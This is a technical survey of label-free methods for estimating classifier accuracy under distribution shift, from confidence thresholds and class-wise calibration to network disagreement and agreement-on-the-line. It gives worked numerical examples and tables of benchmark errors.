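### Population change and data faults together

In the music-service demonstration by Leest and colleagues, importance weighting worked when customers' behaviour changed, and optimal transport worked when a database fault caused customers to be recorded wrongly. Optimal transport assumes that the shift leaves labels unchanged, which *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) defends for causes such as hardware degradation. When both changes happened at once, the error in the estimated F1 score was 0.11 with weighting and 0.36 with transport, compared with 0.06 when assuming no change.

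Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the two changes separately on old, labelled data, a procedure they call counterfactual model testing. Suppose customers' ages are now missing from 60% of records, and the software fills each gap with 33.

1. Use the software's own logs to find out which features the fault affects and how often.
2. Replace the age with 33 in a random 60% of the old records.
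3. Weight the old records to match current customers on features that the fault does not affect, such as country and listening activity.
4. Run the model on the altered records and compute its weighted accuracy from the old labels.

They tested this by simulating faults in 12 datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data, and in three datasets ordered by time. The table gives the error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data.

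| Estimate | TableShift | Music subscribers | Loan default |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Importance weighting on all features | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Optimal transport | 5.79 | 6.27 | 1.61 |
| Fault only | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Population change only | 2.54 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Both | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

Reproducing both changes works best for accuracy in all three columns, but not always for other measures. For the F1 score on loan defaults, reproducing both changes had an error of 3.39 points, compared with 2.90 for assuming no change. The main experiments assume that engineers have identified every fault correctly. In a further test with four simultaneous faults, the error fell as the method used more of them, and identifying one was enough to beat ordinary importance weighting on every dataset and measure.

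Running the same procedure with and without one of the faults can estimate how much repairing that fault would help. In a simulated twelve-week deployment at the music service, a failed database join affected many records in week 6, but repairing it would hardly have improved the model. In week 9, correcting a change in monetary units would have helped most. The combined method identified this repair, but it appeared slightly harmful in a test that ignored the change in customers.

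The estimate failed in week 8, when the model's F1 score dropped sharply. The drop also occurred without the simulated faults, and the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled at the same time. Leest and colleagues do not know the cause. If customers with the same recorded behaviour had become more likely to leave, no weighting of old customers by their features could have reproduced the change. The true labels would have revealed the drop, but in this deployment they took 37 days to arrive.

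## Predicting accuracy from confidence and features, 2017 to 2026

Białek and colleagues' method for tabular models needs importance weights before it can average recalibrated scores over the target inputs. These weights are hard to estimate for images with thousands of pixels. Most researchers who work on neural networks do without them and estimate accuracy from the network's confidence on the target inputs, or from the features it computes while making a prediction.

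### Average confidence

A network with k classes gives each input k probabilities that sum to 1, and its confidence c(x) is the largest of them. If the network is well calibrated on the target, its accuracy there equals its average confidence:

accuracy = E_t[c(x)].

This estimate needs no labels or source data. It can be right even when calibration is imperfect, if overconfidence on some inputs offsets underconfidence on others. But with k classes it is never below 1/k, because the largest of k probabilities is at least 1/k. It will therefore be at least 50% for a two-class model, even one that has become worse than guessing.

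In 2017 Guo, Pleiss and colleagues recommended a simple correction for overconfidence, temperature scaling. Before it outputs probabilities, a network computes one number z_j for each class, its logit. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant T:

p_j = exp(z_j/T) / Σ_i exp(z_i/T).

Setting T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together without changing the predicted class. With two classes, T = 2 lowers a confidence of 96% to 83%. Practitioners choose T using labelled source data, for instance so that average confidence on that data equals accuracy.

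The temperature T that works for the source data often doesn't work for the target data. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise seven kinds of skin lesion in one collection of images, then applied it to seven collections from other institutions. Its average confidence differed from its true accuracy by 20.8 percentage points, and temperature scaling reduced this error only to 11.0 points.

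### Difference of confidences

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, used the source accuracy as a starting point. If A_s is the accuracy on held-out source data, and C_s and C_t are the average confidences on source and target, their difference of confidences (DoC) gives the estimate

A_s − (C_s − C_t).

Take ten labelled source examples, of which the model classifies eight correctly, and ten unlabelled target inputs.

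| | Confidence scores |
|---|---|
| Source | .99 .97 .95 .93 .90 .88 .80 .75 .60 .55 |
| Target | .96 .91 .85 .72 .68 .66 .61 .58 .52 .51 |

The average confidence is 83.2% on the source data and 70.0% on the target data. Average confidence alone gives an estimated target accuracy of 70%. DoC subtracts the 13.2-point drop in average confidence from the source accuracy of 80%, which gives an estimate of 66.8%.

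Equivalently, the formula subtracts the model's overconfidence on the source, here 3.2 points, from its average confidence on the target. DoC is therefore exact if the model is equally overconfident on both, that is, if accuracy falls by one point for every point that confidence falls. Guillory and colleagues also considered learning this relation by regression from other labeled shifted datasets. If accuracy on those had fallen by 1.5 points for every point of confidence, the estimate would be 80 − 1.5 × 13.2, or 60.2%.

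### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues replaced the average with a count. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has three steps.

1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out source data.
2. Find a threshold t such that the share of source inputs with confidence above t equals this accuracy.
3. Report the share of target inputs with confidence above t.

In the example, eight of the ten source scores are above 0.70, which matches the source accuracy of 80%. Only four of the ten target scores are above 0.70, so ATC estimates a target accuracy of 40%.

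| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | mean of the target scores | 70% |
| Temperature scaling | the same after rescaling, with two classes and T about 1.2 | 67% |
| Difference of confidences | 80 − (83.2 − 70.0) | 66.8% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 4 of 10 scores above 0.70 | 40% |

The scores themselves can't show which estimate is right, and Garg and colleagues proved that no method can be right for every shift.

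The threshold does not have to separate right answers from wrong ones. For any t,

accuracy − P(c > t) = P(right, c ≤ t) − P(wrong, c > t),

so the share of inputs above t equals the accuracy whenever mistakes above the threshold are as common as correct answers below it. ATC assumes that the threshold that balances these two groups on the source also balances them on the target. If a new scanner mainly adds confident mistakes, the estimate will be too high. If it mainly makes the model hesitant about cases it still gets right, the estimate will be too low.

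ATC is also sensitive to small changes near the threshold. It would estimate 100% accuracy if every target score were 0.71 and 0% if every score were 0.69, although average confidence would differ by only two points. In the example, any threshold from 0.60 up to just under 0.75 gives the correct source accuracy, but the target estimate falls from 70% to 30% over that range. A source sample of several thousand usually makes this range much narrower, but the estimate can still change sharply if many target scores lie close to the threshold.

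### How large the errors are

Li and colleagues compared these methods on two collections of photographs as well as the skin lesions. They trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, and tested them on 95 corrupted versions of the ordinary, balanced test sets. The table gives the average estimation error in percentage points.

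| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Skin lesions, other institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.5 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 11.7 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| ATC | 4.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| ATC after temperature scaling | 5.0 | 2.7 | 6.9 |

Because DoC removes only the overconfidence already present on the source, the first and third rows show how much calibration deteriorated. On CIFAR-10 the network was overconfident by about 21 points on clean images and about 33 on corrupted ones, so accuracy fell about 12 points more than confidence did, and DoC missed this extra drop. On the skin lesions, DoC removed barely a quarter of the error, so most of the overconfidence at the other institutions was not present on the source.

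ATC had smaller errors on all three collections, possibly because its estimate can fall much further than the average score when scores drop from high to middling values, as in the ten-score example. This helps when accuracy falls faster than confidence. But an error of 7 or 8 points on the skin lesions is still large for a clinic deciding whether to use the model.

### Learning the relation from synthetic shifts

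Deng and Zheng (2021), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, predicted accuracy from the distance between source and target features rather than from confidence. Their method learns from many artificial test sets how much accuracy drops at a given distance.

1. Take labelled images and transform them in many ways, for example by changing backgrounds, colours and angles, to create a large number of test sets with known labels.
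2. Run the classifier on each set. Record its accuracy and the distance between the set's features and those of the training data.
3. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from distance.
4. Compute the distance for the real target and read off the predicted accuracy.

The distance in question is the Fréchet distance, which compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the two sets of features:

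‖μ_s − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_s + Σ_t − 2(Σ_sΣ_t)^{1/2}).

For a single feature this is just the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

A single distance cannot distinguish shifts that lower accuracy from shifts that don't. Suppose a classifier has two features and two equally common classes, but uses only the first feature, which has a standard deviation of 1 within each class and means of 1.5 and −1.5. With a threshold at zero, its accuracy is 93.3%. Moving every input by two units along the second feature gives a Fréchet distance of 4 and leaves the accuracy unchanged. Moving every input by two units along the first feature gives the same distance, but pushes most of one class across the threshold and lowers the accuracy to 65.4%. A regression can predict the right accuracy at distance 4 only if the real shift resembles the synthetic sets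 at that distance. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, acknowledge that the relation between distance and accuracy is often inconsistent.

### One evaluator for many models

The regression also applies to only one classifier, so a new model needs a new regression. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tried to share what the regression learns across models. Their system, MetaEvaluator, is a small neural network. It receives three distances between a model's training data and a target set (Fréchet, Mahalanobis and sliced Wasserstein), which describe the shift, and a list of 512 numbers that describes how that model tends to react to shifts.

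Training alternates between two stages. The algorithm first holds the shared network fixed and adjusts each reference model's list so that the predicted accuracies match the known ones. It then holds the lists fixed and improves the shared network on other data. For a new model, the algorithm fits only its list, which took three steps in the experiments. Adjusting the list alone gave an error of 3.3 points, compared with 11.6 for adjusting all the network's parameters for each model, as the standard meta-learning algorithm MAML does.

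The training data came from 2.5 million generated images and 3.4 million generated database questions. For the images, Pham and colleagues had an image-editing model change the lighting, surfaces, camera position, background or context such as weather, and they discarded results that no longer matched the original label. The database questions were for text-to-SQL, the task of translating a question into the query language SQL. They drew 30,000 test sets of 10,000 examples each from these images and questions. The table gives estimation errors, in percentage points, for models that were not in the reference pool.

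| Method | Image classification | Text-to-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| ATC | 17.49 | 17.72 |
| Difference of confidences | 16.55 | 15.86 |
| Deng and Zheng's regression | 11.80 | 12.02 |
| The model's average accuracy on the most similar labelled sets | 9.74 | 9.74 |
| MetaEvaluator | 3.76 | 3.66 |

The fourth method finds labelled datasets with similar distances and averages the new model's accuracy on them. It beats Deng and Zheng's regression on both tasks, so a model's accuracy on similar data is already quite informative. MetaEvaluator also needs the new model's accuracy on labelled data, in order to fit the model's list, so it avoids labels only for the target.

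Pham and colleagues also applied MetaEvaluator to commercial models that return only text, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. They computed distances between text representations from a separate language model, which requires neither logits nor confidence scores. The average estimation error was 4.71 points.

ATC's error here is more than twice as large as on the skin lesions, and ATC does slightly worse than DoC, whereas Li and colleagues found it clearly better. The models and shifts differ between the two comparisons. In the later comparison, ATC and DoC systematically overestimated accuracy, as one would expect if the shifts produced many confident mistakes. The baselines may also not have been at their best, since Pham and colleagues ran them as competitors to their own method. Either way, one can't use an error figure from one collection of shifts to predict the error on another.

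### When the real shift is unlike the synthetic ones

Pham and colleagues tested how much MetaEvaluator depends on its training data by reducing the coverage of the generated data. The error was 3.06 points with good coverage, 5.23 with coverage of at most one half, and 6.84 with at most one quarter. The choice of reference models mattered as much, with the error reaching 7.47 points when the reference pool included fewer than a quarter of the architectures under test.

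These losses are gradual, and the results still compare well with the other methods in the table. But reducing coverage is a milder test than an entirely new kind of shift. The filter removes image edits that don't preserve the label, so the evaluator is never exposed to a change in the labelling rule, such as a new diagnostic threshold for hypertension. If the patients are the same, such a change leaves every distance at zero, so the predicted accuracy would stay the same.

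A user can check whether the target's distances lie within the range of those in the training sets. The regression is extrapolating if they lie far outside that range, but the estimate may be wrong even when they lie inside it, as the two-feature example shows. Pham and colleagues list calibrated prediction intervals among their aims, but their experiments report average errors rather than how often such intervals contain the true accuracy.

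### Scores from the whole matrix of predictions

Average confidence, DoC and ATC each use one number per input. They can all miss a common failure, in which a network assigns nearly every input to a few classes. Suppose the model from the ten-score example calls every scan from a new scanner "healthy" with 99% confidence, and half the patients are ill. Its accuracy is 50%, but average confidence estimates 99%, DoC 95.8% and ATC 100%.

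Deng and others proposed in 2023 to use the whole prediction matrix, which has one row of k probabilities for each of the n inputs. Deng and colleagues extended this work in October 2025. They argue that a model that copes well with a new dataset should be confident about individual inputs and should also spread its predictions over the classes, a property they call dispersity. The nuclear norm of the matrix P, which is the sum of its singular values, reflects both:

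‖P‖_* / √(min(n, k) · n).

Dividing by the square root keeps the score between 0 and 1. When predictions are split evenly between two classes and all have the same confidence, the score equals that confidence.

In 2023, Lu, Qin and colleagues used optimal transport to estimate accuracy directly. Their method, confidence optimal transport (COT), assigns a provisional label to every target input so that the labels occur in the same proportions as in the source data. It chooses the assignment with the lowest average value of 1 − p_j, where p_j is the classifier's predicted probability for the assigned class j, and takes that average as the estimated error rate. Without the requirement on proportions, every input would receive its most probable label, and the accuracy estimate would equal average confidence. The requirement can only raise the estimated error, so COT's accuracy estimate is never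 higher than average confidence.

Suppose that the ten target scores all belong to predictions of class 1, although the two classes were equally common in the source. COT must move five inputs to class 2, and it moves the five with the lowest confidence because this lowers the estimated accuracy least. Their contributions to the estimate fall from .66, .61, .58, .52 and .51 to .34, .39, .42, .48 and .49, which lowers the estimated accuracy from 70% to 62.4%.

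MaNo, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses a different weakness. The exponential function that turns logits into probabilities exaggerates the differences between them. With two classes and logits of 6 and 2, it gives the first class a probability of 98%. When the outputs seem unreliable by a fixed criterion, MaNo replaces exp(z) with 1 + z + z²/2, which gives the same class 83%. It then raises all the resulting probabilities to the fourth power, averages them and takes the fourth root. Confident predictions score higher than uncertain ones, but the score does not depend on which classes the model predicts. Deng and colleagues therefore group MaNo with the confidence scores.

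The table compares the four scores on two-class predictions that are certain or completely undecided.

| Predictions | Average confidence | Nuclear norm | COT accuracy, equal classes in the source | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, half for each class | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Certain, all for one class | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the nuclear norm and COT distinguish the first two rows. Their advantage depends on the true classes being roughly as common as expected. If 10% of patients are ill and a classifier labels every patient correctly with full confidence, its nuclear norm is 0.89, the same as for a classifier whose predictions are evenly split between the classes and only 89% confident. COT can handle unequal classes if it is given the source proportions, but not a change in those proportions. If an epidemic raises the share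 of ill patients from 10% to 30% and the classifier still makes no mistakes, COT has to relabel 20% of the patients as healthy, so it estimates an error rate of 20%.

Deng and colleagues compared twelve scores on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-C, CUB-200 (200 bird species) and ImageNet-3D. ATC and DoC did well on the first two but less well on the other two with some network architectures. Scores that combine confidence with dispersity generally did best, and the nuclear norm was the most reliable of them. It also remained reliable under moderate class imbalance, though such scores can fail when the imbalance is severe.

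These comparisons use R², the share of the variation in true accuracy across test sets that a straight line through the scores explains. The estimation error also depends on how much accuracy varies between test sets. If the standard deviation is 20 points, an R² of 0.95 still leaves a typical error of about 4.5 points. A nuclear norm of 0.89 does not mean 89% accuracy either. Converting the norm to an accuracy requires fitting the line on shifted sets with known labels, and the conversion can fail for the same reason as Deng and Zheng's regression.

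### Calibrating each class separately

Class imbalance can also make a classifier overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones, and a single correction cannot fix both. Suppose that on the source data a classifier predicts "healthy" for 90 of 100 patients, with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%. It predicts "ill" for the other ten, with an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 80%. Its overall confidence is 91.5% and its overall accuracy 89%, so DoC subtracts 2.5 points from the confidence for both classes.

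At another hospital the network predicts "ill" for half the patients, and its "healthy" and "ill" predictions are each as reliable as before. The true accuracy is 85%. Average confidence is 77.5%, and DoC lowers this estimate to 75%, further from the true accuracy. Correcting each predicted class separately, by −5 points for "healthy" and +20 for "ill", gives exactly 85%.

MOVAL, the tool that Li and colleagues released for medical images, applies this idea to temperature scaling, DoC and ATC by fitting a separate temperature, difference or threshold for each predicted class. Besides the largest probability, it uses three measures of confidence: entropy and a score called Doctor, which use all k probabilities, and energy, which uses the logits. The recommended version, MOVAL Ensemble, averages the calibrated probabilities from three combinations of measure and method.

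Separate thresholds helped most. With temperature scaling and the ordinary confidence score, they reduced ATC's error from 5.0 to 2.8 points on CIFAR-10, from 2.7 to 2.2 on CIFAR-100 and from 6.9 to 4.7 on the skin lesions. The ensemble's errors on the same datasets were 2.8, 2.5 and 3.9. Li and colleagues chose a different set of three components for each kind of task and performance measure. If they used the test results to choose them, the ensemble's reported errors are somewhat too low.

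Calibrated probabilities can be used to estimate measures other than accuracy. For example, if four patients have calibrated probabilities of illness of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the expected number of ill patients is 2.1. If a classifier flags the first two, the expected number of ill patients among them is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. The estimated sensitivity (the share of ill patients who are flagged) is then 1.6/2.1, or 76%, and the estimated precision (the share of flagged patients who are ill) is 1.6/2, or 80%. MOVAL uses a separate calibration for each measure.

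Li and colleagues describe class-wise calibration as comparatively robust to changes in the class prior. But it assumes that a prediction of "ill" is right as often as before, which is false under label shift. The classifier that detects 80% of the sick and clears 95% of the healthy is right for about 64% of the patients it flags when 10% are ill, and about 87% when 30% are ill. If each predicted class had a single confidence value, class-wise calibration would give an error rate of 11.6% at the second hospital. This would be correct under covariate shift, but the true rate under label shift is 9.5%. In an extreme test on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues kept only images from the two rarest classes. Class-wise calibration reduced the estimate's average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large for the estimate to be useful.

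### Where MOVAL fails

The clearest failure is on brain scans of stroke patients. The task is segmentation, or deciding whether each point in the image belongs to a lesion. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and the true lesion, from 0 to 100%. It is the F1 score applied to points, and is more informative than accuracy because nearly every point is healthy. Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on artificially altered scans and on real scans from other scanners or sites, for three organs. The table gives the error in the estimated Dice score, in percentage points.

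| Scans | Average confidence | ATC | MOVAL Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, altered | 17.8 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Heart, other sites | 15.9 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| Prostate, altered | 12.7 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Prostate, other sites | 18.9 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Brain lesions, altered | 23.2 | 15.3 | 2.1 |
| Brain lesions, other scanners | 51.8 | 40.5 | 25.5 |

Artificial changes were a fair guide to real ones for the heart and prostate but badly misleading for brain lesions, even though Li and colleagues used 83 alterations, including rotation, rescaling and noise. The paper's headline error for three-dimensional segmentation, 7.74 points, is the average of three results near 2 and one above 25.

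More labelled source scans would probably not have helped, because the calibration no longer applied to real scans from other scanners. In a separate test, Li and colleagues reduced the number of labelled brain scans used for calibration from nine to one. The error on artificially altered scans rose from 0.5 to 13.5 points, but the error on the real scans from other scanners hardly changed, going from 25.5 to 26.3 points.

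Training methods designed for imbalanced classes can also interfere with class-wise calibration. One such method trains the network to leave a wider margin around rare classes. On a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, MOVAL Ensemble's error in estimating accuracy rose to 12.4 points, compared with 4.5 for ordinary ATC. Li and colleagues suggest sharing parameters among classes of similar size, but this reduced the ensemble's error only to 11.5 points. With a different training method, which gives rare classes more weight late in training, sharing parameters reduced the error from 5.5 to 3.7 points.

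Precision is the hardest measure to estimate. The ensemble's precision estimates were off by an average of 24.1 points across the three classification tasks, compared with 27.3 for the best existing method. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the error was 31.6 points for precision, averaged over classes, but only 2.8 for overall accuracy. An estimate of overall accuracy can be good even when the estimates for individual classes are poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel and rarely predicted classes have little effect on the total. This matters when a positive prediction leads to a biopsy, because the clinic needs to know how often positive predictions are right.

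Li and colleagues recommend comparing the estimates from the four confidence measures and treating a large disagreement as a sign that the shift may be too severe. The brain scans support this advice. With class-wise temperature scaling and thresholds, the error on the real scanners was 16.8 points for energy and 28.8 for the ordinary confidence score, so the two estimates must have differed by at least 12 points on average. On the altered scans, where both worked, the errors were 1.8 and 2.3. But all four measures are computed from the same logits, so when a network is confidently wrong, all four estimates can be wrong in the same way. When the estimates disagree, or fall below the level a clinic would accept, Li and colleagues advise labelling a small sample of the target data.

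## Disagreement between trained networks, 2020 to 2026

A network's own outputs don't reveal when it is confidently wrong, but a second network may give a different answer. In 2020 Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on separate samples of the same data, and counted how often the two disagreed on new inputs. They found that the disagreement rate nearly equalled the error rate. Two networks that each err on 10% of inputs would therefore disagree on about 10%, although the rate could in principle be anywhere from 0%, if they make the same mistakes, to 20%, if they never err on the same input.

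Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the two networks can even share their training data. Different random starting weights, or a different random order of the training examples, are enough to make two networks disagree about as often as they err. The table gives averages for networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differs between the two networks | Test error | Disagreement |
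|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Jiang and colleagues repeated this with other network widths, depths and batch sizes, and on two more image collections. When the networks were trained on separate data, the error was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate. When they were trained on the same data, it was 1 to 1.3 times, so disagreement can understate the error by almost a quarter.

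These networks do not make independent errors. With two classes, two networks that each had a 10% error rate and erred independently would disagree on 18% of inputs. If they disagree on only 10%, both must be wrong on 5% of inputs, so when one errs, the other also errs half the time. The three-classifier calculation and similar methods, which assume independent errors, would estimate an error rate of 5.3% from that disagreement. Disagreement equals the error rate only when errors overlap by a particular amount, so relying on this equality for new data requires a reason to expect the same overlap there.

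### Calibration and the equality

Jiang and colleagues attribute this to calibration. They consider the ensemble of all the networks that a training procedure can produce, and treat the share of networks that predict a class as the ensemble's probability for that class. The ensemble has *class-wise calibration* if, among the inputs that a share q of the networks assign to a class, a share q belong to it.

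Take two classes, and all the inputs that a share q of the networks assign to class 1. Two networks drawn at random disagree on such an input with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Calibration means that a share q of these inputs belong to class 1, and a random network errs on those with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q belong to class 2, and the network errs on those with probability q. The error rate is therefore also 2q(1 − q). Since the error and disagreement rates are equal for every q, they are equal over the whole population. Jiang and colleagues call this the *generalisation disagreement equality* (GDE).

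For example, if 80% of the networks call each scan in a group "ill", and 80% of those patients are ill, then the disagreement between networks and the average error of a single network are both 32%. A majority vote of the ensemble would be wrong about only 20% of the scans.

Disagreement and error need to be equal only on average across inputs. If every network misclassifies the same scan, error on that scan is 100% and disagreement is zero. In a calibrated ensemble, the networks disagree more than they err on other inputs, which offsets such cases. Jiang and colleagues prove that when calibration is inexact, disagreement and error differ by at most the ensemble's calibration error, suitably averaged over classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, this bound was 4 to 10 percentage points, while the actual differences were 1 to 3.

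The theorem concerns averages over all the networks that the procedure can produce, so it doesn't explain why a single pair usually gives nearly the same figure. Two networks alone make a very badly calibrated ensemble, because the share of them that predicts a given class can only be 0, ½ or 1.

### Calibration under shift

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, gave a shorter proof that makes the weakness easier to see. Let p_k(x) be the share of networks that assign input x to class k. Two random networks agree on x with probability Σ_k p_k(x)². A random network would be correct on x with the same probability if the true label were drawn from these p_k(x). The disagreement rate is therefore the ensemble's estimate of its own error, much as average confidence is a single network's estimate of its own accuracy, and it contains no information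 about whether that estimate is right.

Suppose a new scanner leads 90% of the networks to call a group of scans healthy, when half of these patients are ill. Two networks picked at random then disagree on 18% of the scans on average, but the average error is 50%. One would need the missing labels to detect that calibration has failed, and with those labels one could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this circularity to their paper as a caveat after reading a draft of the note.

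Kirsch and Gal also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their calibration on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. On both sets, calibration got worse as they included inputs with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The theorem's bound is therefore loosest where disagreement is high. But error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, apart from a constant offset, so disagreement can evidently track error for some reason other than calibration.

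The results under larger shifts are mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of image (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the other styles, using the same seven kinds of object throughout. With networks pretrained on ImageNet, the equality held roughly, except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li and colleagues found that GDE had an average estimation error of 14.9 percentage points over 18 groups of shifts, the highest of the methods they compared. GDE's average error was about 6 points on satellite images and 25 on handwritten digits.

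### Accuracy on the line

A constant offset could be corrected if one could measure it without labels. One approach starts from Recht and colleagues' finding that models' accuracy on the old test images predicted their accuracy on the re-collected ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in many other shifts, using more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model's source accuracy against its target accuracy and found that the points often lay on a nearly straight line, usually well below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal.

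The line is straightest on the *probit* scale. The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84.1% and 2 for 97.7%. The probit spreads out accuracies near 100%, which bunch together on an ordinary scale.

The linear fit had an R² of 0.995 from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, 0.996 from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression fell on the same lines as neural networks. Training for longer, or on more source data, moved a model along the same line.

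Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which such a line must appear. Two equally common classes have normal distributions centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy whose probit is

θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

Now let the target multiply μ by α and σ by γ, and let it also move the centres in a random direction. With many features, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to θ and hardly affects the classifier. This leaves

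Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy).

The slope α/γ is the same for every classifier. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a source accuracy of 93.3% corresponds to a target accuracy of 85.3%, and 84.1% corresponds to 75.8%. The lines fitted to real data also have an intercept, which this model does not produce.

The model depends on the shift being unrelated to the classifiers. If an adversary chooses the shift's direction after seeing θ, the linear relationship no longer holds. It also fails if the target adds equal noise in every direction but the source varies more in some directions than in others. To test this, Miller and colleagues added two kinds of noise to CIFAR-10. R² was 0.44 with equal noise in every direction and 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images.

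The most worrying failure is on the tumour-detection images from WILDS, where models with 95% accuracy on the source data had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy at a new hospital. Held-out source accuracy was almost useless for predicting accuracy there, and researchers needed labels from the new hospital to discover this.

Pretraining can also put a model on a different line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the ordinary line for CIFAR-10.2 (another re-collected set) and for satellite images, but followed a different one for wildlife photographs. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR images without any training on CIFAR followed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on both sets. Two versions of CLIP, a foundation model trained on images paired with text, lay between that line and the ordinary one. The line for networks trained from scratch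 therefore can't be assumed to hold when estimating a pretrained model's accuracy.

### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, made the same kind of plot for pairs of networks, with each pair's agreement rate on the source on one axis and on the target on the other. Neither rate requires labels. When the accuracies lay on a line, so did the agreement rates, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept.

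| Target | Accuracy line: slope, intercept | R² | Agreement line: slope, intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.84, −0.22 | 0.999 | 0.86, −0.21 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.77, −0.29 | 0.999 | 0.84, −0.23 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.95, −0.31 | 0.997 | 0.97, −0.27 | 0.993 |
| Satellite images | 0.95, −0.16 | 0.998 | 0.95, −0.12 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.70, −0.04 | 0.738 | 0.41, −0.09 | 0.424 |
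| Tumours, new hospital | 0.37, 0.05 | 0.263 | 0.38, 0.08 | 0.226 |

The match between the slopes and intercepts of the agreement and accuracy lines does not follow from GDE, because it also holds for pairs of poor networks and for networks with different architectures, whose agreement does not equal their accuracy. It seems to occur only in neural networks, since the two lines have different slopes and intercepts for random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and linear models. Baek and colleagues have no explanation for the match.

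The simpler of their two estimators, ALine-S, has four steps.

1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled source data.
2. Measure the agreement rate of every pair of networks on the source and on the target.
3. Convert the agreement rates to probits and fit a line, with slope a and intercept b.
4. Convert each source accuracy to a probit, multiply it by a, add b, and convert the result back to an accuracy.

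Suppose that networks A, B and C have source accuracies of 90%, 85% and 80%, and the following agreement rates.

| Pair | Source agreement | Probit | Target agreement | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 88% | 1.175 | 77.0% | 0.739 |
| A and C | 84% | 0.994 | 72.4% | 0.595 |
| B and C | 80% | 0.842 | 68.2% | 0.473 |

The three points lie on a line with slope 0.80 and intercept −0.20. Network A's source accuracy has a probit of 1.282, so the probit of its target accuracy should be 0.80 × 1.282 − 0.20 = 0.825, which corresponds to 79.5%. The estimates for B and C are 73.5% and 68.2%.

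ALine-S uses the target agreement rates only to fit the line. The other estimator, ALine-D, also takes account of how far each pair lies from it. For every pair it sets the average of the two unknown target probits equal to

Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a · [average source accuracy probit − Φ⁻¹(source agreement)],

and solves all these equations together by least squares. With three networks, this changes A's probit by r_AB + r_AC − r_BC, where r is a pair's vertical distance from the line. Suppose many other networks have fixed the line, and that A's agreement with B and with C is 0.05 below it while the agreement of B and C is on it. ALine-D then lowers A's probit by 0.10, and its estimated accuracy from 79.5% to 76.6%. The reasoning is sensible, since a network that has fallen out with the others more than usual has probably deteriorated more than they have.

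The next table gives estimation errors in percentage points. ATC, which counts the inputs above a confidence threshold, was generally the most accurate of the earlier methods in the test.

| Target | ALine-D | ATC | Agreement taken as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
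| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Wildlife photographs | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Tumours, new hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |

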